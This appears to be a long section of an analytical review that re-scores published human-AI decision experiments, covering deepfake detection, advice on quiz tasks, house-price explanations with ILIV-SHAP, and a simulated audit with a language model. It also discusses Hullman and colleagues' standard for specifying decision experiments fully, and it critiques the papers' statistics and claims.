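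People's reported shares are somewhat higher than the simple ones, as expected, because their stated confidence also carries information. As another check, the model's published scores, without recalibration, have an average Brier score of 0.913, which is 65% of the way from 0.75 to 1. The original data and the re-scoring therefore agree closely.

The re-scoring also differs from the original paper in that it values one person's answer at a time, and a single person's answer was much less informative about these videos than the model's. The original paper's claim of similar accuracy depends on averaging many people's answers, which cancels out much of their individual error. By the simple calculation, the volunteers' averaged answers, which were right on 80% of videos, would be worth about 36% of the total instead of 10%. The 2025 figures are consistent with the original finding, but they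 are a better guide to what one person watching a video can contribute.

### What the seven features add

To find out which visible information people had left unused, Guo and colleagues calculated how much human-complementary information each label held. They repeated the calculation with the model's estimates, and then the revised answers, in place of people's first answers. In the 2024 paper, they averaged each label's contribution over every possible combination with the others, because a label may be useful only together with other signals, as the colored flag was in the earlier example.

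Of the seven labels, the one for a flickering face added the most to people's unaided answers and the least to the model's estimates. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model used flicker effectively and people didn't, and that helping people notice it could improve their decisions.

The original paper seems to say the opposite. Groh and colleagues found that a flickering face raised people's accuracy at detecting a deepfake by 24 percentage points, compared with 17 for the model, and they described both as adept at picking up on it. But people can notice a flicker and still give answers that don't fully reflect it. One person may answer "80% fake" after seeing a face flicker, while another gives the same answer about a real video on a hunch. An agent that sees only the number can't tell these cases apart, but one that also sees the flicker label can. The model gave many deepfakes a 98%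 or 99% probability of being fake, so the label could add almost nothing. The value the label adds to people's answers is therefore good evidence that those answers could be improved, but weaker evidence that people overlooked the flicker.

The result for skin color needs even more care. Knowing whether a dark-skinned person was present added more to the model's estimates than to people's answers. Guo and colleagues infer from this that people relied more on this information than the model did. They caution that the label is subjective and that they don't use it for causal claims, though "relied on" is hard to read as anything but causal.

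Skin color does not in itself indicate whether a video is fake. In a sample of 50 videos, 12 of which show someone with dark skin, the label could be useful for two reasons. Deepfakes may by chance be more or less common among those 12 than among the rest. Or the label may indicate when an answer is less trustworthy, as a red flag did in that example. Groh and colleagues found that the model's accuracy was 11.8% lower on these videos and people's was 8.8% lower, although the difference for the model could easily be due to chance (p = 0.187). If the model really was less reliable there, the label would add value to its estimates because the agent could use it to decide when to discount them. This would produce the reported pattern even if people never took skin color into account.

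Third, people who saw the model's estimates still left most of the same information unused. The labels added about as much to their revised answers as to their first ones, with only a slight drop for flicker.

The seven yes-or-no labels also leave out most of what a viewer can see, such as a blurred hairline, a mouth that moves oddly or a mustache that doesn't sit right. The most valuable cue that people missed may not be among the labels. These omissions would normally make the ceiling too low and therefore every reported share too high. But with only 50 videos, the labels and the model's exact estimate together come close to identifying each video, which raises the ceiling.

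### Did people simply rely on the model?

Participants changed their answers in only 24% of trials, and their revised answers carried 30% of the value. If they had copied the model, their revised answers would have been its estimates and would have carried 65%. These results are evidence against Guo and colleagues' conclusion that participants were "simply relying on AI predictions" and not working through what the predictions told them, which they based on how little people's use of the features changed.

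The feature results are also evidence that people didn't copy the model. Flicker added much less to the model's estimates than to people's first answers, and skin color added more. The values for people's revised answers stayed close to those for their first answers. If people had copied the model, the values would have matched the model's.

A weaker version of the claim may be right, that people who changed their answers moved toward the model without rewatching the video. The median participant took 22 seconds to give a first answer and only three seconds to adjust it or leave it alone, which is too short to rewatch a ten-second video. But participants didn't use the advice most of the time, so this weaker claim applies only to a minority of cases.

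An ideal agent with both a person's first answer and the model's estimate could reach at least 65% of the total value, up from 15% with the first answer alone. Participants' revised answers reached 30%, so by this rough measure they captured at most three tenths of the gain the estimate made possible.

Participants would have done far better if they had adopted the model's answer whenever it leaned one way and kept their own whenever it gave exactly 50%. They would have been right on 40 of the 43 videos where the model leaned one way. On the other seven, recruited participants gave the truth an average probability of about 0.70, so they would probably have been right on about five. That makes roughly 45 out of 50, or 90%, compared with the 73% they achieved. Following this rule would have taken no skill at spotting the model's errors. But participants didn't know how accurate the model was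 on these videos, and its record in the contest would not have justified so much trust.

Most of the loss seems to have come from following the model too rarely. People's answers moved across 50% in 12% of trials. Even if every switch had corrected an error, their accuracy would have risen only to 78%, below the model's 80%. Participants also followed a better predictor too rarely to match it in the hotel review task and the yes-or-no predictions of re-arrest.

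Guo and colleagues suggest explanations as a remedy, particularly ones that draw attention to signals the model has used well and people haven't. Flicker is the obvious candidate. Groh and colleagues had proposed telling people which kinds of video the model tends to fail on. For example, its accuracy on real videos was about 22% lower when two people appeared, while people's accuracy showed no similar drop. This experiment tested neither idea, since it included no explanations. Current detectors can write explanations, but in *XPlainVerse*, a benchmark of a million real and manipulated images, Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues (2026) warn that these often sound plausible but have little basis in what the image shows.

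### Why advice can hurt a real user

An ideal agent can't lose from advice on average, because it can always ignore it. Real users can. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, split the effect of advice into two parts:

$$\text{gain from advice} = v(A\mid H) - \text{behavioral penalty}$$

Here $v(A\mid H)$ is the most that an ideal user who already has the person's information $H$ could gain from the AI's signal $A$. The penalty is what the person loses by combining $A$ and $H$ badly, and is zero for an ideal user. If the penalty exceeds $v(A\mid H)$, the person would have been better off without the advice.

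Their main example of such a mistake is correlation neglect, in which people treat the AI's advice as independent evidence although it rests partly on facts they have already considered, so they count those facts twice. In the model, a person estimates an unknown quantity and is penalized by the squared error. Advice always helps if less than half of the AI's information overlaps with the person's. If more than half overlaps, advice from a weak AI makes the estimate worse, and the AI must be sufficiently strong to make up for the double counting.

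Suppose the person's information and what everyone knew beforehand each have a precision of 1, and the AI's signal has a precision of 0.5. The person already has three quarters of the AI's information. Without the AI, the person's expected squared error is 0.50. Using the advice ideally lowers it to 0.49, but counting the shared information twice raises it to 0.52. If the AI's signal had a precision of 1.2, even someone who double-counted would improve slightly, to 0.49.

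In the deepfake experiment, advice helped on average, so the penalty was smaller than the value of the model's estimates. The penalty was still large, at least the 35-point gap between the 65% in the model's estimates and the 30% in people's revised answers. The true penalty may be larger because the 30% already includes the ideal agent's corrections. Double counting is unlikely to be the main cause, since it would make people give the advice too much weight, and most participants didn't change their answers at all.

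The model's advice appears to have clearly harmed people's judgments of the Kim and Putin videos, but advice can mislead even an ideal user on a particular video. Someone who knew only that the model was usually right would have been justified in moving toward its estimate of 2%, even though that estimate was wrong. To avoid this mistake, people needed to know that the model might not work on lip-synced fakes, which its estimate didn't indicate.

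## Whether calculated information value predicts what people gain

In the deepfake experiment, people gained much less from the model's estimates than an ideal agent could have. That gap would matter less to someone choosing between two AIs or two explanations if the option with the higher calculated value also helped people more. Guo, Ustun and Hullman's prediction for the product reviews is poor evidence that it does, because they made it after the results came out. Hullman's group has also compared calculated values with measured gains on four quiz-like tasks, in a new experiment on house prices and in a simulated audit of language models.

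### Four tasks, one kind of advice

In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues gave people 32 questions with two possible answers each. Depending on the task, participants judged which period a painting came from, which American city a photograph showed, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, or whether someone in census data earned at least $50,000 a year. They answered on a slider, saw advice on the same scale, and answered again. They did not see the correct answers during the task.

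The researchers created the advice without an AI, by averaging the answers of about 50 earlier participants and randomly moving half of these averages by a fifth of the scale, toward or away from the right answer. They told one group that the advice came from an AI and another that it came from a person. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), which uses the same data, says they did not use an AI because the sets of questions were too small to be of much use for training one.

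In *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2025) used squared error to re-score all 34,783 predictions by 1,088 people. They wrongly describe the advice as a classifier's confidence. For each task, they calculated the advice's human-complementary value, which is how much it would lower the error of an ideal agent that already had people's first answers. They then compared this with how much the advice lowered people's own error.

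| Task | Calculated value | People's error alone | With advice | Reduction | Reduction ÷ value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.243 | 0.185 | 0.058 | 33% |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.214 | 0.177 | 0.037 | 23% |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.200 | 0.186 | 0.014 | 12% |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.196 | 0.162 | 0.034 | 37% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the calculated value predicts the improvement. Art has the highest calculated value and sarcasm the second highest, which matches the order of the measured reductions in error. But cities have the lowest value, even though advice on cities reduced people's error two and a half times as much as advice on census questions. With only four tasks, two random rankings would agree at least this well one time in six. The correlation between calculated value and error reduction is 0.69, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from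 zero about 31% of the time.

A much simpler measure, how much more often the advice is right than unaided people are, predicts the reductions at least as well. Among Vodrahalli's American participants, this lead in accuracy was 10.9 percentage points on art, 8.4 on cities, 6.0 on sarcasm and 3.0 on census, and its correlation with the reductions is 0.93. Four tasks are too few to show that the lead predicts better, but they provide no reason to prefer the more elaborate measure.

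The tasks also differ in who took part. To avoid mixing groups, Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, kept only 15,063 of the predictions, from 471 Americans who had read that the advice was 80% accurate. Guo and colleagues used all the predictions, so their art and sarcasm figures include people in the United Kingdom and Asia, and their art figures also include people who had read that the same advice was 65% or 95% accurate. The cities and census figures come only from Americans who had read that the advice was 80% accurate.

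The calculated value for art looks too high as well. An ideal agent can always answer 50%, which has a squared error of 0.25, so a value of 0.177 leaves it with an average squared error of at most 0.073. If its probabilities are accurate, the share of questions it gets wrong is at most twice its squared error, or about 15%. The advice was wrong on 23% of the art questions, and people were wrong on 34%. The agent could do that much better than both if it recognized the paintings. There were only 32, each with three possible pieces of advice, so the exact position of the advice on the slider nearly identifies the painting, but participants couldn't use it that way.

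Tasks with higher calculated value also had more participants, with at least 537 for art, 286 for sarcasm, 98 for census and 94 for cities. This may be a coincidence, but an agent that learns from data to recognize questions would get better at it with more data, which would raise the calculated value without making the advice more useful to people.

Vodrahalli and colleagues' own comparison is stronger evidence that gains depend on more than information. They labeled the same advice as either an AI's or a person's, so an ideal agent would have drawn the same value from it under either label. On art questions, the advice raised accuracy by 11.8 percentage points with the AI label and 7.1 with the human label. The label made a smaller difference on cities (6.2 and 3.7) and census (3.5 and 2.4), and none on sarcasm, where most people expected a human to do better than an AI. People changed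 their answers more often when they believed the source was good at the task.

### Why the ratio is only a rough guide

The reduction is measured from people's raw answers, which include their overconfidence, while the value is measured from an ideal agent's reading of those answers after it has corrected the overconfidence. The last column of the table is therefore not the share of the advice's information that people used.

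Someone who is right on 66% of questions but always claims to be certain would have a squared error of 0.34. If seeing an adviser sometimes disagree taught them to report 66% instead, their error would fall to 0.22, even though they had learned nothing about any particular question. This reduction would count toward the ratio. Vodrahalli's participants had a reason to exaggerate, because their bonus rose in proportion to the confidence they placed in the right answer. On art questions, their first answers had an error of 0.243, barely better than answering 50% every time, although about two thirds of those answers were right.

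A cleaner measure would compare the information in people's answers before and after the advice, as the deepfake re-scoring did, but Guo and colleagues don't report that comparison for these four tasks.

### From SHAP to ILIV-SHAP

For the house-price experiment, Guo and colleagues built an explanation around the information-value calculation. It extends SHAP, a widely used method that divides the credit for a prediction among the features of the case. SHAP starts from the AI's average prediction and reveals the features one at a time, recording how much the expected prediction changes at each step. Since each change can depend on which features were already revealed, SHAP averages over every possible order. The contributions then add up to the difference between the AI's prediction for this case and its average prediction.

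Suppose an AI's average prediction is $180,000 and it predicts $260,000 for one house. If floor area alone would move the prediction to $200,000 and material quality alone would move it to $240,000, SHAP credits $20,000 to the area and $60,000 to the materials. SHAP doesn't indicate whether the prediction is right or whether the buyer already knew this.

ILIV-SHAP reveals the features in the same way but records a different quantity, the instance-level information value. Let $v$ be the AI's actual prediction and $v'$ the prediction expected from the features revealed so far:

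$$\text{ILIV}(v') = \mathbb{E}\left[u(a^*(v',A^H),s)\mid V=v\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[u(a^*(A^H),s)\mid V=v\right]$$

Here $a^*(v',A^H)$ is the ideal agent's best action if it has the person's guess and believes that the AI predicted $v'$. In the example, the calculation works as follows:

1. Take all the houses for which the AI predicts $260,000.
2. Score an ideal agent that has only people's guesses about them.
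3. Tell the agent that the AI predicted $200,000, the figure based on floor area alone, and score it again. It does worse than it would with the true prediction, because $200,000 is misleading for these houses.
4. Do the same for the other combinations of features, and credit each feature with its average effect on the score.

In the experiment, the display listed the ordinary SHAP contributions but ranked the features by their ILIV-SHAP values and highlighted those above a threshold. In one of the paper's screenshots, the AI predicted $134,900 for a house. The lack of a fireplace lowered the prediction most, by $13,300. The feature ranked first by ILIV-SHAP lowered it by only $6,200, but people couldn't work out what that feature meant.

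The method doesn't guarantee such a result. Suppose the AI simply adds up a separate effect for each feature, and the ideal agent takes a weighted average of the person's guess and the AI's prediction, with weight $w$ on the prediction. With squared error, the ILIV-SHAP value of feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i^{\text{ILIV}} = w^2\,(v-\bar v)\,\phi_i^{\text{SHAP}}$$

where $\bar v$ is the average prediction. People's guesses affect only $w$, which is the same for every feature. In this simple case, ILIV-SHAP can't single out what people have overlooked. It just favors the features that pushed an unusual prediction furthest in the direction it went. More complicated models can depart from this pattern, as the screenshot does.

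### Two equally accurate AIs

Guo and colleagues recruited 421 Americans through Prolific. Each guessed the sale prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, from six features, then reviewed the same houses with an AI's predictions and could revise their guesses. Four features were easy to understand: the year built, the living area, the garage capacity and the number of fireplaces. The researchers disguised the other two, the year of remodeling and a rating of the materials and finish, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaled their values.

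One AI used all six features and the other only the four readable ones. The researchers added noise to the six-feature AI's inputs to keep it from being more accurate, and both AIs missed the sale price by about 14% on average. But the six-feature AI's predictions would lower the average error of an ideal agent that had people's guesses by 4.61 percentage points, compared with 2.00 for the four-feature AI's.

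For each AI, some participants saw only the prediction, some also saw SHAP contributions, and some saw the SHAP contributions with the ILIV-SHAP ranking and highlights. Each of the six groups had 62 to 79 people. The researchers asked in advance whether the calculation could identify the AI that would help people more, so this was a forecast, unlike the earlier comparisons. They also predicted that the highlights would work best for the six-feature AI.

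The table shows how far each group's average error fell between the first and second guesses, in percentage points of the sale price.

| Display | Six-feature AI | Four-feature AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| With SHAP | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| With SHAP and ILIV-SHAP | 6.94 | 5.31 |
| All displays together | 6.24 | 5.96 |

Across all displays, the six-feature AI helped slightly more than the four-feature AI, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.555 after correction for multiple comparisons, about 0.14 without it). The advantage came entirely from the groups shown ILIV-SHAP. The four-feature AI helped more among people who saw only a prediction, which is the simplest test of the calculation, though that difference could be due to chance. It also helped more among people shown ordinary SHAP.

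For the six-feature AI, adding ILIV-SHAP beat both SHAP alone (p = 0.002) and no explanation (p = 0.010). For the four-feature AI, it did worse than both by a similar margin. The paper doesn't report a test of this loss, but its published standard deviations imply uncorrected p-values of about 0.01 against SHAP and 0.003 against no explanation. With both AIs combined, error fell by 6.14 points with ILIV-SHAP, 6.03 with SHAP and 6.15 with no explanation.

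These results are weaker than the claims in the abstracts. In the abstract of the 2025 version, Guo and colleagues claim to show that their measure can identify which AI will best complement people. They dropped that sentence from the abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They kept the claim that ILIV-SHAP reliably reduces error more than SHAP, without mentioning that this held for only one of the two AIs.

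The p-values are probably too small as well. The tests treat each participant's 12 revisions as independent, but someone whose first guesses were far off had more to gain on every house. If the correlation between one person's revisions is just 0.1, the corrected p-value for ILIV-SHAP's advantage over SHAP with the six-feature AI is about 0.07.

The reductions also come from a regression that gives extreme errors little weight, which may have helped the group with the best result. That group's final guesses differed from the AI's prediction by an average of 30% of the sale price, compared with 21% for the SHAP group and 23% for the group without explanations. But the middle half of its guesses were about as close to the AI's prediction as those of the group without explanations, so a few people must have ended up very far from it. The group's plain average error might therefore look less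 favorable.

### Gains above the calculated maximum

An ideal agent could gain at most 2.00 points from the four-feature AI, but participants gained about 6. The reason is the same as for the ratio in the quiz-like tasks. If everyone guesses too high, an ideal agent corrects for this before it sees any AI's prediction, so the correction doesn't count toward the AI's value. Participants may notice their mistake only when they see the predictions.

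Such an error is likely here because the prices come from a data set published in 2011, and many participants probably had a more recent or more expensive housing market in mind. A few predictions from either AI would have shown them roughly what houses in Ames cost. This may account for much of the improvement and for the similar gains from both AIs. If so, the experiment mostly measured something that the calculation leaves out by design. Telling everyone the average price at the start would have removed most of this effect and made the experiment a better test.

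People may also have used the six-feature AI's extra information badly. That information came from Features X and Y, so the AI's predictions often changed for reasons participants couldn't judge, and they may have discounted those changes. In Amin and colleagues' terms, a higher informational value would then have come with a higher behavioral penalty. Highlighting the two features as a source of information people lacked could have lowered that penalty. This explanation fits the gain from ILIV-SHAP with the six-feature AI, but not the loss with the four-feature AI. People who saw ILIV-SHAP with the four-feature AI ended up about as close to its predictions as those who saw SHAP alone, so they don't seem to have rejected its advice.

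Guo and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept because they built the complementary information into it. Few real AIs differ from people so neatly. But this favorable design should have made an advantage for the six-feature AI easy to detect, so the lack of one without the highlights is more informative.

### A language model in place of people

The auditing demonstration by Guo, Ustun and Hullman concerns explanations of a model's inner workings. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite each list as a combination of a few patterns, called features, drawn from a set of thousands. Ideally, each feature is active on one recognizable kind of text, such as insults. An auditor who sees the active features may notice something about the model that its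 output doesn't reveal.

The researchers trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. For each test comment, they picked one of the models at random and had it continue the text. The judge had to decide from the comment and the continuation whether the model had been trained on toxic comments. In five conditions, the judge also saw descriptions of the most important of the autoencoder's 8,192 features, from one feature up to five.

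Qwen3-14B, a language model with downloadable weights, wrote the descriptions of the features and then acted as the judge, with no human participants. Guo, Ustun and Hullman treat its answers as simulated human decisions but don't compare them with those of real auditors, so the results can't show whether the calculation predicts what people would gain.

For an ideal agent, the value of the features rose up to the third and then leveled off. Three features gave it all but about 4% of the total value. The features also contained more than half of the information that the judge's unaided answers lacked. The judge itself gained very little accuracy:

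| Features shown | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

The calculated values don't match the judge's gains well. The fourth and fifth features have almost no calculated value, but they account for half of the judge's total gain. A weaker judge may benefit from repeated evidence that an ideal agent doesn't need. If real people are like this judge, designers who stop adding features when the calculated value levels off would stop too early.

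Guo, Ustun and Hullman conclude that the judge extracted too little of the available information and suggest training as a remedy. But the judge had little chance to do better, because it received only the feature descriptions, one case at a time, and never learned whether it had been right. The ideal agent knows from labeled cases which features are typical of each model, even if their descriptions have nothing to do with toxicity. The judge was also asked whether the model was "toxic/harmful", which isn't quite the same as whether the model had learned from toxic comments.

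The comparison with no features also has a small flaw, because only the prompts with features begin by describing Qwen as a model security analyst. This probably matters little, since the prompt with one feature has the same opening and produced no gain.

A more basic problem is that the ceiling depends on Proposition 1, which assumes that the agent can compute the explanation from the case and the prediction. Here, the unknown state is which model wrote the continuation. If the features came from that model's internal numbers, as they would in a real audit, they could reveal which model it was even when both would have written the same text. The proposition would then not apply, and the value of the comment text would no longer be an upper limit on what the features could add.

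The group has since begun to use the calculation as a training target. In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a language model to produce signals for decision-makers, rewarding it for information that existing decisions lack. They report that, in tests on synthetic data and on real tasks involving domain experts, the method recovers known complementary information and gives plausible explanations of it. Testing whether people decide better with these signals would require measuring their decisions with and without them.

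## Which published experiments can be scored at all

The ideal agent in these reanalyses often knows things that the participants had no way to learn. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that researchers can blame a low score on human bias only if the experiment gave participants enough information to find the best answer. They test this by checking whether an ideal agent who perfectly perceived what the experiment provided could have found that answer, and most of the studies they examined fail.

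### What participants need to know

Hullman and colleagues set three requirements:

- The task has a right answer, and participants face some uncertainty about it.
- Participants know enough about how signals and outcomes are related to work out how likely each outcome is. Researchers can state how common the outcomes are and how reliable the signals are, or teach this with labeled examples. They can also show a signal that directly gives the probability of each outcome, in which case participants don't need the base rate.
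- Participants know a scoring rule that gives every possible answer a definite score.

Researchers should also analyze the answers with the scoring rule they gave participants, because a different rule can make a different answer best. However, if participants reported probabilities under a proper scoring rule, researchers can safely re-score those probabilities with another proper rule.

One of the paper's examples is an imaginary study of flight booking. Participants start with $10 and see 20 flights, each with an AI's prediction of whether it will be late. They lose 50 cents whenever they book a late flight or turn down a punctual one. The researchers tell them that the AI is right 80% of the time, but not how many flights are late. People who also see an explanation follow wrong predictions more often, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance.

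Suppose the AI is right about 80% of the late flights and 80% of the punctual ones. If half of all flights are late, a prediction of "late" is right 80% of the time, and an ideal agent with no other information follows it. If only one flight in ten is late, the same prediction is right just 31% of the time, because false alarms outnumber correct warnings. The agent should then book every flight, which costs it $1 on average, while following the AI costs $2. Participants can't tell which of these rates applies. Someone who assumes that half of the flights are late will sensibly follow the AI, and if only one in ten is late, the researchers will count this as overreliance.

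In the full example, participants also see the AI's confidence in each prediction. Hullman and colleagues object that this is the probability that the prediction is correct given the flight's features, not given the prediction itself. But the features normally determine the prediction, so a probability based on all of them already accounts for it. The objection does hold if the confidence is accurate only on average. If one flight in ten is late, a score of "80%" could cover "late" predictions that are right 31% of the time and "on time" predictions that are right 97% of the time.

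### Where people can lose points

When participants do have the necessary information, researchers can try to find out where they went wrong. Hullman and colleagues divide the shortfall into four losses, illustrated here with the flights:

- **Prior loss** comes from wrong beliefs about how common the outcomes are, such as assuming that half of the flights are late when one in ten is.
- **Receiver loss** comes from failing to extract the information in a signal, for example by misreading a chart.
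- **Updating loss** comes from combining the signal with prior beliefs incorrectly. Someone may know that one flight in ten is late and still treat a "late" prediction as 80% reliable.
- **Optimization loss** comes from choosing badly given one's own beliefs, such as turning down a flight that one expects to be punctual. It also includes slips from tiredness or inattention.

Misunderstanding the task can contribute to all four kinds of loss, so a test for any one of them also tests whether participants understood the instructions.

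In the flight study, a person who wrongly believes that half of the flights are late makes the same choices as one who knows the true share but ignores it. If researchers never told participants the true share, they can't know whether a participant reasoned badly or guessed the share wrong.

These categories also don't match the earlier split by Wu and colleagues into belief loss and optimization loss. Someone who overestimates how often flights are late but otherwise reasons perfectly reports probabilities that are too high in a consistent way. An ideal agent reading those reports can correct them, so the error counts as optimization loss in the earlier split and as prior loss in the newer one. Hullman and colleagues leave open how to estimate their four losses and under what conditions that is possible.

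### The audit

To see how often researchers meet the standard, Hullman and colleagues randomly sampled 46 studies from a survey of experiments on human-AI decision-making. The survey covered papers from computing and computational-linguistics venues between 2018 and 2021. The standard doesn't apply to seven of the 46, which dealt with matters like perceived fairness or musical taste. The other 39 all drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions.

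| Did participants have enough information to find the best answer? | Studies |
|---|---|
| Yes, in every condition | 7 |
| Yes, in some conditions | 3 |
| No | 25 |
| The paper gives too little detail to tell | 4 |

Ten of the 39 studies (26%) met the standard in at least one condition. Hullman and colleagues add that "at best, over 70%" of the studies gave participants no chance to do well by the researchers' own measure. That figure is too high for a best case, because the share would be 64% if all four unclear studies met the standard and 74% if none did.

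They don't count how often each piece of information was missing. In her blog post *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making*, which discusses an earlier draft, Jessica Hullman (2024) gives the example of re-arrest studies that don't tell participants how common re-arrest is. She also mentions comparisons between groups that received different information, such as when only some groups got feedback after each decision. In other studies, participants learned the AI's accuracy on a test set but then saw cases on which its accuracy was different.

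Problems with scoring were at least as common. In 25 of the 39 studies, the researchers analyzed answers with a different rule from the one they used to pay participants. In 14, they paid a flat amount that didn't depend on the answers, at least in most conditions. Even researchers who gave people enough information rarely compared participants' scores with the best attainable score, and some wrote as if 100% accuracy were possible when it wasn't. According to the published coding table, only four studies both met the information standard in every condition and used the same rule for pay and analysis.

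These counts depend on the coders' judgment. Two of the authors divided the studies between them and discussed the difficult ones, so only one person coded many of them. The earlier draft excluded 11 of the sampled papers and found that 6 of 35 studies passed, while the final version excluded seven from the same number of papers. The coders also accepted flat pay as a clear scoring rule, although it rewards every answer equally, and two of the ten studies that passed used it. They seem to have been too strict with Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, which the table lists as using different rules for pay and analysis even though Lai and Tan paid per right answer and analyzed the share of right answers. Perhaps the coders were thinking of the experiment's measure of trust, for which participants earned nothing.

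### Room for improvement and human error

A ceiling can measure how much better someone could have done with the available signals, so it doesn't matter what participants knew. Calculating it requires only data on signals, outcomes and people's answers, plus a way to score those answers. For example, if one flight in ten is late and people who follow the AI are right 80% of the time, they could gain ten percentage points by always predicting that flights will be on time. Telling them how common delays are might be enough to produce that gain.

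Calling those ten points a human error is a stronger claim. Let $R_{\text{told}}$ be the score of an ideal agent that sees the same signals but knows only what the researchers told participants. The behavioral loss then has two parts:

$$R_V - B = (R_V - R_{\text{told}}) + (R_{\text{told}} - B)$$

The first part is the loss from information that participants never received, and only the second can be their mistake. In the flight study, an agent that assumed even odds of a delay would follow the AI and score 0.80, just like the participants, so the entire gap would be due to missing information. Hullman and colleagues' definitions allow for such an agent, which might learn how signals relate to outcomes from a few labeled examples. But its score depends on what it assumes about the information the researchers left out, so an underspecified study has no single $R_{\text{told}}$.

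Participants may also beat an agent that knows only the instructions, because they bring their own knowledge. Hullman and colleagues suggest collecting people's unaided answers and treating the task as a choice between the human's answer and the AI's, as Guo and colleagues did in 2024. This accounts for what participants know that the researchers don't. But the ideal agent still knows how reliable the human's and the AI's answers are on each kind of case, which participants may have had no way to learn.

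An experiment's ordinary comparisons can still be valid even if it fails the standard. For example, a randomized experiment can show that an AI's advice improved decisions, but not that people without the advice reasoned badly.

### What the re-scored experiments told participants

The audit included Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews and Bansal and colleagues' experiment with product reviews and LSAT questions. It did not include the re-arrest and deepfake experiments, so they are assessed below by the same standard, using what is known of their designs.

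| Experiment | Frequency of outcomes | Reliability of the AI | Result in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Not mentioned in the description of the procedure | "87%", in one of the main groups | Met in some conditions |
| Product reviews | Not needed with calibrated confidence | Calibrated confidence, plus feedback | Met |
| LSAT questions | One right option in four | Rescaled confidence, plus feedback | Met (coded with the product reviews) |
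| Re-arrest | 42% | A calibrated risk estimate, without feedback | Not in the sample |
| Deepfakes | Half | The model's estimate, but not its accuracy on these videos | Not in the sample |

For the hotel reviews, whether a shortfall counts as an error depends on what participants were told. People who saw a heatmap lost points mostly by following the AI too rarely, but Lai and Tan never told them how accurate it was, so their caution wasn't clearly a mistake. The group told that the AI was 87% accurate scored 74.6%. If the AI is equally accurate on genuine and fake reviews, someone with no other evidence should follow it as long as they think between 13% and 87% of the reviews are fake. These participants therefore had nearly all the information they needed, and it is fair to call most of their 12-point shortfall an error. Overconfidence doesn't seem to explain it, since only about 18% of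 participants across the experiment overestimated how many reviews they had judged correctly.

The product reviews meet the standard more fully. Bansal and colleagues adjusted the AI's confidence to match how often it was right, explained what the confidence meant, and gave feedback after each of the 50 reviews. The audit counts the pay rule as different from the accuracy measure because participants earned bonuses for reaching certain totals of correct answers. This difference probably matters little, because if a participant's chances of being right on different items are independent, the answers that maximize accuracy also maximize the chance of reaching any total. The bonuses could still change how hard people tried.

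The LSAT task easily meets the standard, because the right answer follows from the text and an ideal agent needs no information about the AI. But Guo and colleagues measured how well people chose between their own answer and the AI's. The rescaled confidence could make the AI look much more certain than it was, and participants had only 20 questions in which to learn when it failed. The large discrimination loss shows how much participants could gain from better information about the AI's mistakes, and it is a human error only in the sense that they failed to solve the questions themselves.

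In the re-arrest experiment, participants knew the base rate, earned money for accuracy, and saw a probability that an ideal agent could have used directly. But they received no feedback on the profiles they judged with the tool, which gave them less reason to trust it, so their reluctance to follow it is hard to classify. Fogliato and colleagues also found that participants often predicted re-arrest for profiles they themselves gave less than a 50% chance of re-arrest. This is a clearer error and, given how they were paid, counts as optimization loss whatever they thought of the tool.

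Fogliato and colleagues also describe earlier research in which how well people compared with an algorithm depended on the information they were given. One well-known study found that laypeople predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool. Later researchers replicated this result, but found that people did considerably worse than the algorithm when they did not learn the outcomes, as participants in the original study had.

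In the deepfake experiment, participants knew that half of the videos were fake, but not how well the model did on these videos. So it isn't clearly an error that they failed to use most of the model's information. Comparing participants' own squared errors with the ceiling would also be unfair, because Groh and colleagues used a score that rewarded exaggeration, which squared error penalizes.

In most of these results, "loss" is best read as the distance from the highest achievable score. A high reliance loss means that people would have scored higher by following the AI more or less often, but it doesn't mean they were foolish to follow it as often as they did.

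### The objection from realism

Doctors and judges rarely know the base rate in their own caseload or an AI's accuracy on it, and no one gives them a scoring rule. An experiment that supplies all three may measure behavior that never occurs outside the laboratory. Deepfake detection is an example, because people normally come across fake videos without looking for them. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) reports a survey in which people who had not been warned about deepfakes identified them with 51% accuracy, compared with 66% for the forewarned participants in Groh's experiment. The two studies differed in other ways, but telling people what to look for may well have made the task easier.

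Hullman and colleagues reply that leaving out information doesn't make an experiment realistic. The goals and beliefs people have outside the laboratory don't automatically carry over into a paid online task. Participants fill the gaps with their own guesses, and there is no reason to expect the mix of guesses to resemble real behavior. In another imaginary study, people decide whether to vote after seeing an election forecast, but they give up nothing by voting and their vote doesn't affect the simulated result. Some may vote because they think it counts, and others because they would in real life. The researchers can't tell which forecast display led to better decisions, because they never defined a good decision.

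This convincingly answers researchers who want to call people biased while leaving the task vague. It doesn't show that fully specified experiments generalize better, and Hullman and colleagues call any step from an experiment to the real world "a leap of faith". In the comments on her post, Hullman raises a related concern that comparing doctors with an AI on the same scans may leave out the further information doctors would gather in practice.

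Researchers can still study how people behave without this information, as long as they describe the behavior without grading it. They could also give the base rate and the AI's accuracy to a random subset of participants. The difference in scores between the two groups would show how much of the shortfall the missing facts explain, and the uninformed group would remain closer to ordinary practice.

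## How the ceilings were estimated and how firm they are

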